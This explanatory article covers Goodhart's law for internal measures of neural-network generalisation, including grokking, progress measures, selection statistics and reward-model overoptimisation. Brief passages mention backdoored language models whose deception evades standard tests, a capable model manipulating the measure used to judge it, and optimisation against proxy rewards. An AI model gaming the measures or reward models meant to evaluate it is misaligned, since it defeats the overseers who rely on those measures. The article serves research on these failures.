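# Goodhart's law and internal measures of generalisation in neural networks

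## Internal measures of generalisation and how they become targets

An internal measure of generalisation is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's weights, activations or output confidence to judge how well the network will do on inputs outside its training data. Computing it after training does not affect the network. The measure becomes a target when researchers use it to choose which training run to keep, or add it to the objective that training optimises. According to Goodhart's law, a 1975 remark about monetary policy, a statistical relationship tends to weaken once people use it to control outcomes, so a measure that becomes a target may predict generalisation less well.

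### Loss, accuracy and generalisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. An input passes through a series of layers, each of which turns the incoming numbers into new ones (the activations), and the last layer gives a probability for every possible answer. Training changes the weights in small steps so as to lower the training loss, which is large when the correct answers to the training examples get little probability. For *n* training inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and with $\theta$ standing for all the weights together, the usual form is

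$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Addition modulo a prime shows what this number does not measure. With the prime 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and sums wrap round, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The full addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 equations. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on a random fraction of the equations in such tables and kept the rest for testing. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol with no internal structure, so nothing in the input shows that 51 is next to 50. Power and colleagues liken filling in the missing equations to solving a Sudoku.

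The network trains on half the table, about 4,700 equations. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 97 answers, its loss is log 97, or about 4.57, and if it puts 90% on each correct answer, its loss is about 0.11. Test accuracy is the share of the remaining equations for which the network gives the correct answer the highest probability. A lookup table that stores the training equations and guesses at random elsewhere would get every training equation right and roughly 1% of the others. A network that carries out modular addition would get them all right. The two can have the same training loss because they differ only in generalisation, meaning performance on inputs that were not used for training.

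### Why look inside the network

The obvious way to tell whether a network generalises is to test it on fresh labelled data, and an internal measure adds less when such data is plentiful. A program can compute the labels for modular addition. In other fields a person has to make them, such as a radiologist reading each scan, and a project may have too few to set some aside for testing. Many internal measures need only unlabelled inputs or the existing training data.

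Test accuracy is also coarse, because it depends only on which answer the model ranks first. If the probability of 13 as the answer to 60 + 50 rises from 1% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, accuracy does not change. The loss on the test equations would reflect that change, but it may not reflect a mechanism that is still forming inside the network and has little influence on the outputs yet. Progress measures are meant to fill this gap. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a progress measure as one number calculated from the inside of a model, such as its weights or activations. The number changes gradually while a mechanism develops, so researchers can follow the mechanism before the model behaves any differently.

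Grokking, the extreme case of a skill that arrives late, is Power and colleagues' term for generalisation that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. Typically, training accuracy rises to nearly 100% early on, while test accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then climbs steeply to the same level. In the example that opens their paper, division modulo 97 with half the table for training, training accuracy reaches that level in under 1,000 steps and test accuracy takes close to a million. Someone who watched only accuracy might well have stopped the run long before test accuracy rose. The pattern may not extend far beyond arithmetic. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking typically needs small algorithmic datasets and that attempts to observe the standard form in realistic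 settings have failed so far. Barez and colleagues also say it occurs almost exclusively in closed domains, though they acknowledge that general-purpose language models have shown something conceptually similar.

Some models have abilities that do not show in their ordinary outputs, which is called hidden competence. A score on ordinary test questions will understate what such a model can do. Barez and colleagues describe a related case of language models with a backdoor, whose deceptive behaviour standard tests miss but researchers could detect from the activations. This is hidden behaviour and not quite hidden skill, but the argument for looking inside the model is much the same.

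### Weights, activations and confidence

Internal measures differ in what a researcher needs to compute them. The simplest need only the weights. One of these is weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plot training and test loss against it in *Omnigrok*. Sharpness is how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, so computing it also requires the training set. A related but more elaborate measure is the local learning coefficient, which, as Barez and colleagues explain, captures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weight settings grows as one relaxes the limit on the loss. Smaller values mean that the surrounding loss surface is flatter, in a broad sense.

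Measures on activations need inputs to run through the network, but often don't need labels for them. For example, researchers can estimate effective dimensionality by feeding in a few thousand sums, recording the activations of one layer, and calculating roughly how many directions carry most of their variance. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations, is also a measure of this kind, but it needs labels for that property.

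Output confidence is the easiest internal measure to get. One version is the highest probability the network gives to any answer, averaged over unlabelled inputs. Although it is calculated from the network's output, it counts as internal because the calculation uses no correct answers.

A formula that doesn't use test labels has no built-in connection to test accuracy. The connection is usually a correlation observed in some collection of networks, for example between low effective dimensionality or high confidence and good generalisation, perhaps with a theoretical argument to support it. Goodhart's law is about correlations of this kind.

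### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks wanted a quantity they could manage as a step towards controlling inflation. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, that each country chose the monetary aggregate (a particular definition of the money supply) that had been most stably related to nominal incomes until then. Research encouraged this approach. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* quotes an earlier Bank of England paper that had found equations of this sort accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Britain moved to a new system of monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart described the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

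By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property boom and bust would have weakened them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the aggregates the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A bibliography by the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), which hosted the conference, traces the first reference to the law to his paper on the British experience. In *Goodhart’s law* he describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. The better-known wording is more categorical than his and comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure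 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A correlation can be real and still break down when someone tries to exploit it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and, let us suppose, with births a year or so later. But a government that restricts ring sales to slow population growth will be disappointed, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. Similarly, an internal measure may track test accuracy closely across hundreds of runs in which nobody tried to improve it, but that record does not establish whether the measure will still track accuracy when someone does.

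In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms that can produce this effect. For internal measures, the term can also cover milder cases, where the relationship weakens or reverses but does not disappear.

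### Overfitting the data and overfitting the measure

A network overfits its training data when it does much better on the training examples than on new ones. In the conventional account, as Jeffares and van der Schaar describe it, a model with enough capacity can take the shortcut of memorising the training labels, and the gap between training and test accuracy reveals this. When a team overfits a measure, the gap is between the measure, which keeps improving, and the generalisation it stood for, which does not. Both failures can lead to poor test accuracy, so they are easy to confuse.

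Overfitting the data and failure of the measure can each occur without the other. Suppose that low effective dimensionality has gone along with good generalisation in past runs. If a network memorises half the addition table and has high effective dimensionality, it has overfitted its data, and the measure is working because the high value correctly warns of this. Now suppose someone optimises a network for low effective dimensionality so strongly that every sum produces nearly the same activations. The low value would suggest good generalisation, but the network gets nearly all the training and test equations wrong. The gap between training and test accuracy is therefore close to zero, and the network has not overfitted its data.

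Goodhart's law also applies to labelled test sets. If a team tries thousands of settings and keeps the one with the best accuracy on the same hundred sums, it is choosing partly for luck on those sums, and the winner's score will overstate its accuracy on new sums. Researchers therefore want a held-out measure that no training or selection decision has used.

### From reading a measure to training on it

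Let the measure be average confidence over *m* unlabelled sums $x_j$ from outside the training set, with *c* running over the 97 possible answers:

$$C(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{c}\, p_\theta(c \mid x_j).$$

Suppose that confident networks have also been accurate ones in earlier runs, so that *C* looks like a decent stand-in for test accuracy.

The mildest way to make *C* a target is to use it to select among trained networks. A team trains fifty networks on the same half of the table, with different random starting weights and settings, computes *C* for each and keeps the network with the highest value. Since *C* plays no part in training, the team can only end up with a network that ordinary training would have produced. The risk is that the team picks a confident network that has memorised its training examples over a less confident one that has learned to add. Selection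 pressure grows with the number of candidates, because the most confident of fifty networks is less typical than the most confident of five. Using *C* to decide when to stop training, or what value to give a setting, works the same way.

Adding the measure to the loss goes further. Training now minimises

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta) - \lambda\, C(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ fixes how much confidence counts against the ordinary loss. (For a measure that should be low, such as sharpness, the sign is a plus and the term is a penalty.) Every step now moves the weights partly towards higher confidence, and training can arrive at networks that it would otherwise hardly ever reach. Some of the gains are worthless. Multiplying the last layer's outputs by ten, just before they turn into probabilities, raises the top probability on practically every sum and changes no answer at all. The training loss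 still ties down the answers to the 4,700 training equations, but on the remaining sums a confident wrong answer improves the extra term just as much as a confident right one.

Weight norm has long been a target in this sense. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, which under plain gradient descent is equivalent to penalising the squared weight norm. Power and colleagues used a form of weight decay in most of their experiments. A small weight norm at the end of such a run is partly due to weight decay, so it is poor independent evidence that the network has generalised.

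The third use is as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an answer, a rule scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score could be the network's own confidence. If it outputs 13 for 60 + 50, the reward is the probability it gave to 13. Making an answer more probable then also raises its reward next time, whether or not it is correct. If confidence is the whole reward, the objective includes no correct answers to counter this, and a network that outputs 0 for every sum with complete certainty earns the maximum reward.

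Ordering the three by pressure is only a rule of thumb. A penalty with a tiny $\lambda$ may do less harm than a choice among ten thousand runs, and other terms in the objective can limit the damage from a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant tie the importance of Goodhart effects to how much optimisation power is applied to the proxy, whatever form that power takes. But they distinguish selection from intervention, in which someone acts on the system that generates the number, and penalties and rewards seem to fit better under intervention.

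In practice the uses can blend. Barez and colleagues propose a loop that monitors a quantity, possibly a progress measure, at checkpoints during training, intervenes when it leaves an acceptable range fixed in advance, and then evaluates the model again. The intervention might be a return to an earlier checkpoint, which is selection, or an extra regularisation term, which changes the loss. If the second evaluation relies on the same quantity that triggered the intervention, it cannot distinguish a repaired model from one in which only that quantity has returned to the acceptable range. Barez and colleagues know of no published system that runs the whole loop at scale.

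## How optimisation weakens the link between a measure and its goal

The simplest model of a Goodhart effect treats the measure as the goal plus an error:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

*M* is the internal measure, with its sign chosen so that higher is better, and *G* is true generalisation. The error $\xi$ (xi) is everything else that affects *M*, such as the random starting weights or the particular inputs the researchers used to compute it.

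Suppose that across many training runs *G* and $\xi$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average run then has *G* = 0, and a run with *G* = 1 generalises better than about 84% of the others. The correlation between *M* and *G* is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, which would seem fairly high for an internal measure.

If a team trains 100 networks and keeps the one with the highest *M*, the winner's expected *M* is about 3.55, because the largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51 and *M* has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. *G* and $\xi$ vary equally, so each contributes half of a high *M* on average, and the winner's expected *G* is about 1.77, half its expected *M*. Choosing by *G* itself would have given an expected *G* of about 2.51. Selecting by *M* still helps a good deal, because a network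 picked at random has an expected *G* of 0.

For normal distributions with mean zero, the general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\; m.$$

The fraction does not depend on how many runs the team chose from. With 10,000 networks, the winner's expected *M* rises to about 5.45 and its expected *G* to about 2.72, so selecting from more networks improves expected generalisation but also increases the amount by which *M* overstates it.

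The correlation between *M* and *G* weakens to about 0.30 among the top 1% of runs by *M*, because these runs have similar values of *M* and differ mainly in how that value divides between *G* and $\xi$. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use "benign" for this situation, where the measure stops being informative among the best candidates but the goal keeps rising. They show that it stays benign when *G* and a normally distributed error are correlated, provided that *G* varies more than the error.

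### Errors with heavy tails

The benign result depends on extreme errors being very rare. A normal variable exceeds its mean by five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million draws. Very large values are far more common under a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, whose probability density falls in proportion to $x^{-\beta}$. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse selection under several combinations of goal and error. They keep the top fraction $\alpha$ of candidates by *M* and follow the correlation between *M* and *G* inside that group as $\alpha$ shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful. The error is independent of the goal in every row below.

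| True generalisation *G* | Error $\xi$ | Effect of ever harder selection on *M* |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | *G* keeps rising; the correlation fades very slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | *G* rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | *G* rises, then falls back to the average of unselected runs |
| Power law | Power law with a sufficiently thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
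| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation turns negative |

The correlations are negative even though the error is independent of the goal, because under a power law, the expected amount by which an error exceeds a threshold grows with the threshold. If $\beta$ = 3.5 and only runs with *M* of at least 3 are kept, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula gives an expected *M* of 5 for runs with *G* = 0 and about 4.33 for runs with *G* = 1. The worse runs need a larger error to reach 3, so they are expected to exceed it by more. Among the runs kept, a higher score is therefore a sign of worse generalisation.

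El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this to derive a rough limit on selectivity. For heavy-tailed errors, the measure can stop being useful once $\alpha$, the fraction of candidates kept, falls to about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between *M* and *G* over all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half. With 0.99, it is about the top 14%. Safely taking the top 1%, roughly equivalent to choosing the best of 100 runs, would need a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is much looser for normal errors. If the error's standard deviation is a fifth of the goal's, the measure stays useful down to about the top four in a million.

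Test accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the rows with a goal between 0 and 1 probably describe it better than the normal model does. Whether the errors of internal measures have heavy tails is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common such tails are in real applications.

### Why independent noise is not enough

*Constructing Goodhart*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to explanations of this kind. It points out that adding unrelated noise to the goal doesn't produce a model in which optimising something close to the goal gives worse results than not optimising at all. If the noise stays roughly constant in size, the measure will tend to be highest where both the noise and the goal are high, so it still makes sense to maximise the measure.

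The objection still holds when the error has heavy tails, if "worse" means worse than no selection. When the error is independent of *G*, a run with higher *G* is at least as likely to clear any threshold on *M*, so the runs that clear it have an average *G* at least as high as that of the whole collection. In the power-law case, the expected *G* falls from its peak, but only to that of a run picked at random. If selection brings the expected *G* below that level, the error must depend on *G*.

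When the error depends on the goal, selecting on *M* can lower *G* without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a setting in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of *G*, but a thicker tail where *G* is worse. A researcher could not detect this dependence from the error's mean or variance, yet the expected *G* goes to minus infinity as selection on *M* tightens. A thinner tail does not always prevent harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a case where large errors occur with low values of a goal that cannot fall below zero. In that case, hard selection drives the goal towards zero, and it does so faster when the error's tail is thinner.

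A simpler case may be closer to what happens with neural networks. Suppose an internal measure works well, except that one run in a hundred collapses into a state with a near-perfect reading and test accuracy at chance. A team that uses the measure to pick the best of five runs will choose a collapsed network about 5% of the time. With fifty runs, this rises to about 40%, and with five hundred, to over 99%. The measure could therefore appear reliable in a small pilot and still fail almost every time in a large search.

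El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm that adjusts its suggestions to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows. Their measure was the user's estimated satisfaction, calculated with a wrong value for how strongly past content shapes those tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The setting with the highest measure had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the best setting scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this toy model as compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that choosing the setting with the highest measure can give a poor result even when the measure correlates strongly with the goal overall.

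*Constructing Goodhart* argues that optimising a measure does harm only when the measure can be raised at the expense of something else that matters to the goal. In the old story about Soviet nail factories, planners rewarded the number of nails and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Adding machines raises the number without affecting size or strength, so the count is a fine measure for decisions about machines. Using a smaller mould, however, raises the number by making each nail smaller. Harm also depends on the starting point. If the mould was chosen at random, it is as likely to be too big as too small, so a push for more nails may well improve both their number and their size. The post suggests that most real systems have already made the improvements that require no trade-off, so they sit near a Pareto optimum, where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. Even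 there, pushing for more nails may help at first if the factory was making too few, but continued pushing eventually does harm.

A comment under the post illustrates this with a geometric example. The goal is *x* + *y*, only *x* can be measured, and the possible points fill the disc $x^2+y^2\le 2$. Inside the disc, raising *x* while *y* stays the same always improves the goal, so *x* looks like a good measure. The best point is *x* = *y* = 1, on the edge, where the total is 2. Raising *x* to its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$ forces *y* down to 0, and the total falls to about 1.41. By the same reasoning, a penalty on an internal measure might help a badly tuned network but hurt a well-tuned one.

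### Four mechanisms

The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish go back to an earlier post by Garrabrant, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and they often occur together.

The overstatement in the worked example is regressional Goodhart. A team that keeps the most confident of fifty networks is selecting partly for whatever made that network confident by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is the mildest of the four types, since the candidate with the highest *M* is still the best choice. A held-out measure with independent errors can estimate the chosen network's generalisation without this overstatement.

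In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose that in ordinary runs a smaller weight norm goes with better test accuracy. The smallest possible norm belongs to a network whose weights are all zero, which gives each of the 97 answers in modular addition the same probability. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The researchers may have fitted too simple a relationship, such as a straight line over a range where the true curve looked straight. Or the relationship itself may change, as it does when a network's weights become too small for its outputs to depend on its inputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

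Causal Goodhart arises from intervention, as in the earlier example of raising a network's confidence by scaling up its last-layer outputs.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with a different goal. For example, a buyer might accept a model only if its activations have low effective dimensionality. The seller can compute the dimensionality of every layer on several sets of inputs and report the lowest value. This doesn't require a better model, and the seller may even deliver a worse one that happens to have one very compressed layer. A model capable enough to manipulate the measure could cause the same problem without a human seller.

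The four kinds of Goodhart effect correspond fairly closely to different uses of a measure. Choosing among finished runs exposes a team to regressional and extremal effects. Using the measure as a penalty or reward adds causal effects. Adversarial effects can build on any of the other three, for instance when a seller searches for extreme cases.

### Three causal pictures

Whether a penalty on *M* improves *G* depends on why the two were correlated. With arrows pointing from cause to effect, the possibilities are

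$$M \to G, \qquad\qquad G \to M, \qquad\qquad M \leftarrow X \to G.$$

If a measure causes generalisation, optimising the measure improves generalisation, within limits. Suppose that small weights prevent a network from storing the training equations as a lookup table. Shrinking the weights would then remove the memorising solution and leave the one that performs addition. The shrinking would still have to stop at some point, because a network whose weights are all zero cannot add, and it must not damage anything else that generalisation needs.

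If the measure results from generalisation, raising it directly does not improve *G*. A network that has learned modular addition might be highly confident in its answers to new sums because its output for the right answer has a wide lead over the others. Multiplying the outputs by ten widens the lead without any learning. Manheim and Garrabrant call this intervening on an intermediary, since the lead is the link between the goal and the measure. Afterwards, confidence is high for both good and bad networks, so it no longer helps to tell them apart.

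When a measure and its goal share a cause *X*, the effect of optimisation depends on whether it changes *X* or only the measure. Suppose that networks trained on a larger share of the addition table both generalise better and have lower effective dimensionality. Penalising effective dimensionality does not change the amount of data, so there is no reason to expect it to improve generalisation. Training on more data improves generalisation and lowers effective dimensionality. But once every run uses the same large share, the amount of data no longer causes differences between runs, and any remaining correlation comes from other sources. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both rise, while the correlation between them probably falls.

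In the worked example, a network that a team selects for *M* = 3.55 has an expected *G* of 1.77. If the team instead takes an average network, with *M* and *G* both at 0, and raises its *M* to 3.55 by scaling the outputs, *G* stays at 0. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, causal effects disappear when one only samples candidates with a high measure, without causing the high value.

Past runs cannot show which of the three pictures applies, because all three can produce the same correlation. Changing *M* and then measuring accuracy on fresh data is more informative, but there are usually many ways to change *M*. Gradient descent with a penalty moves in the direction that lowers the combined loss fastest, which need not resemble the way *M* improved in ordinary training. So if one method of lowering effective dimensionality helps, that is only weak evidence that another will.

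### Measured curves for reward models

The most detailed measurements of a proxy under increasing optimisation pressure come from reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers use their scores to train language models. A reward model scores text and is not an internal measure of generalisation, but researchers can vary the optimisation pressure on it over a wide range and measure how well the goal is met.

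To avoid the expense of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and recorded the gold score. They did this either by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model generates *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights.

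They expressed pressure as a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far optimisation has moved the distribution of answers from the original one. For best-of-*n* the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the best of 100 lies at about 3.6 and the best of 60,000 at about 10. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

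where the first formula is for best-of-*n*, the second is for reinforcement learning, and each has its own constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the selected fraction above). Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The first peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero when *d* has doubled. The second peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested its prediction up to *n* = 60,000, which is stronger support than a fit to points already seen.

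The normal model explains why the goal rises at first but not why it later falls. The largest of *n* normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$ and *d* grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log n}$, so with normal errors the goal should rise almost linearly with *d*. Gao and colleagues accordingly associate regressional effects with the linear term, where they appear as the difference between its slope and the slope of the proxy score. They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal effects, where optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect adversarial effects, because they judged the models too weak for adversarial strategies, and they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

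Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. When Gao and colleagues compared language models of two sizes, the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for both. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance and acted much like stopping early. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so *d* is a poor scale for comparing how strongly different methods optimise.

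Later work supports the general shape more clearly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgements to stand in for the goal. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, which has the same form as the best-of-*n* curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so these data give little support for that formula's logarithmic term.

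Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the optimiser knows about them only through *N* pairwise comparisons. They prove that no policy within a KL divergence *K* of the original can gain more than

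$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pN)\}},$$

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies even to a perfect measure. For the best of 100, with *K* about 3.6, it allows a gain of at most 2.69 standard deviations, and choosing by *G* itself in the worked example achieved 2.51. The second limit comes from the data, and it grows extremely slowly. On this account, developers should let *K* grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising harder than that risks overoptimisation.

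To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log N}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{N}$ and 57.1% for $N$. Plain $\log N$ explained 99.0%, so that proxy gives little evidence for the square root, although the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The fits cover only the height of the peak, not how steeply the gold score falls beyond it. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had already written, and left tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

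Training on more comparisons can improve a reward model. Sharpness and weight norm, however, have fixed formulas, so extra data may make their values less noisy but will not remove errors caused by the formula.

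## How progress measures for grokking are built and what they track

The best-known progress measures for grokking are much more specific than sharpness or weight norm. Researchers worked out how one trained network does addition, then designed measures that track that mechanism as it forms.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs as training data and applied strong weight decay. Each training step used the whole training set, so an epoch is one step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

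The trained network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* sits on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Going up by 113 always comes to a whole number of turns, so the wrapping in modular addition happens by itself. The network's embedding, the vector of numbers that stands for each input symbol, contains the sines and cosines of these angles. The middle layers multiply them together and combine the products, which gives the angle of the sum. With $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$, the rule for the cosine is

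$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\,\cos B - \sin A\,\sin B.$$

The last layer then scores each candidate answer *c* by how well its angle matches:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k g_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $g_k$ is the weight on each frequency. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. These scores, called logits, become probabilities in the final step.

A single frequency would not be very reliable. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of about 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, which is almost a full turn. The network uses five "key frequencies" (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

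Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one key frequency from the logits made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful. Removing the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers (about 4.73). These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because they come from changing the mechanism and observing the effect on the outputs.

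### Restricted and excluded loss

Each of the two progress measures repeats one of these deletions at every checkpoint. A Fourier transform over the whole addition table rewrites the logits as a sum of waves. Let $\ell$ be the logits, $\bar\ell$ their constant part and $P\ell$ the part made of waves at the five key frequencies. Then

$$\ell_{\text{restricted}} = \bar\ell + P\ell, \qquad \ell_{\text{excluded}} = \ell - P\ell.$$

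Restricted loss is the network's loss when only its key frequencies are kept. It measures how well the partly formed circuit could do alone. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. A memorised lookup table should be spread over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones should barely affect it. Removing them should raise the loss much more if the network relies on the circular algorithm for its training answers.

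Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Both measures therefore changed during about 8,000 epochs in which training and test loss stayed flat. The network was gradually switching from its lookup table to the algorithm on the training examples, but what was left of the table still caused errors on new sums. The sudden jump in test accuracy came only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed the rest of the table.

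Both measures require the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network. The task does not favour frequency 14 over 15, for example, because multiplying every number by a nonzero constant modulo 113 preserves addition and only rearranges the frequencies. Someone monitoring a new run before it had generalised would therefore not know which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues also tracked a Gini coefficient, which measures how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies without specifying which ones. It requires less knowledge of the final network but gave less warning, because it rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping.

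Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one task and took a lot of manual work to find. They also have no general threshold for predicting when the jump will come.

### The Fourier gap in parity

The idea of hidden progress came from an even simpler task. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of *n* values, each +1 or −1, where the correct label *y* is the product of the values at *k* secret positions. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A guess based on two right positions and one wrong one is correct exactly half the time, so knowing only some of the positions does not help predict the label. The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly.

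Barak and colleagues argue that training makes steady progress towards the right positions, through what they call a Fourier gap in the gradient, rather than finding them by random search. If the search were random, some runs should succeed early, but they ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start.

Consider one neuron with weights *w* and activation function $\sigma$. Early in training, the average push on its weight for position *i* is roughly proportional to

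$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,\right].$$

If position *i* is one of the secret ones, its value appears twice in $y\,x_i$ and cancels, leaving a product of *k* − 1 values. Otherwise $y\,x_i$ is a product of *k* + 1 values. The expectation is then a Fourier coefficient, which measures how strongly $\sigma'$ correlates with that product. The Fourier gap is the amount by which the coefficients for *k* − 1 values exceed those for *k* + 1 in size. When there is such a gap, the relevant weights receive larger updates than the irrelevant ones, and the effect accumulates over many steps before the error changes noticeably. For an idealised architecture trained with very small steps, Barak and colleagues proved that the error is at least 49% for nearly all the time before convergence.

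Barak and colleagues arrived at the Fourier gap without taking apart a trained network. Nanda and colleagues describe them as proving that training would amplify a certain mechanism and then defining a progress measure heuristically. Barak and colleagues had still chosen the task and knew its solution. In both cases, someone had to know what the network would learn before they could measure its progress, and nobody knows this for most tasks of practical interest.

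Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, make a related complaint about measures of grokking in general. They argue that weight decay pulls a network into a region of small weights, and that existing measures describe properties of networks in that region without proving that those properties are necessary. Their own proposal is much simpler to compute. It is the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers,

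$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\lVert\phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\rVert,$$

where $\phi(i)$ is the embedding of *i*, *p* is the prime and $\phi(p)$ means $\phi(0)$. They report that it changes almost exactly as test loss does.

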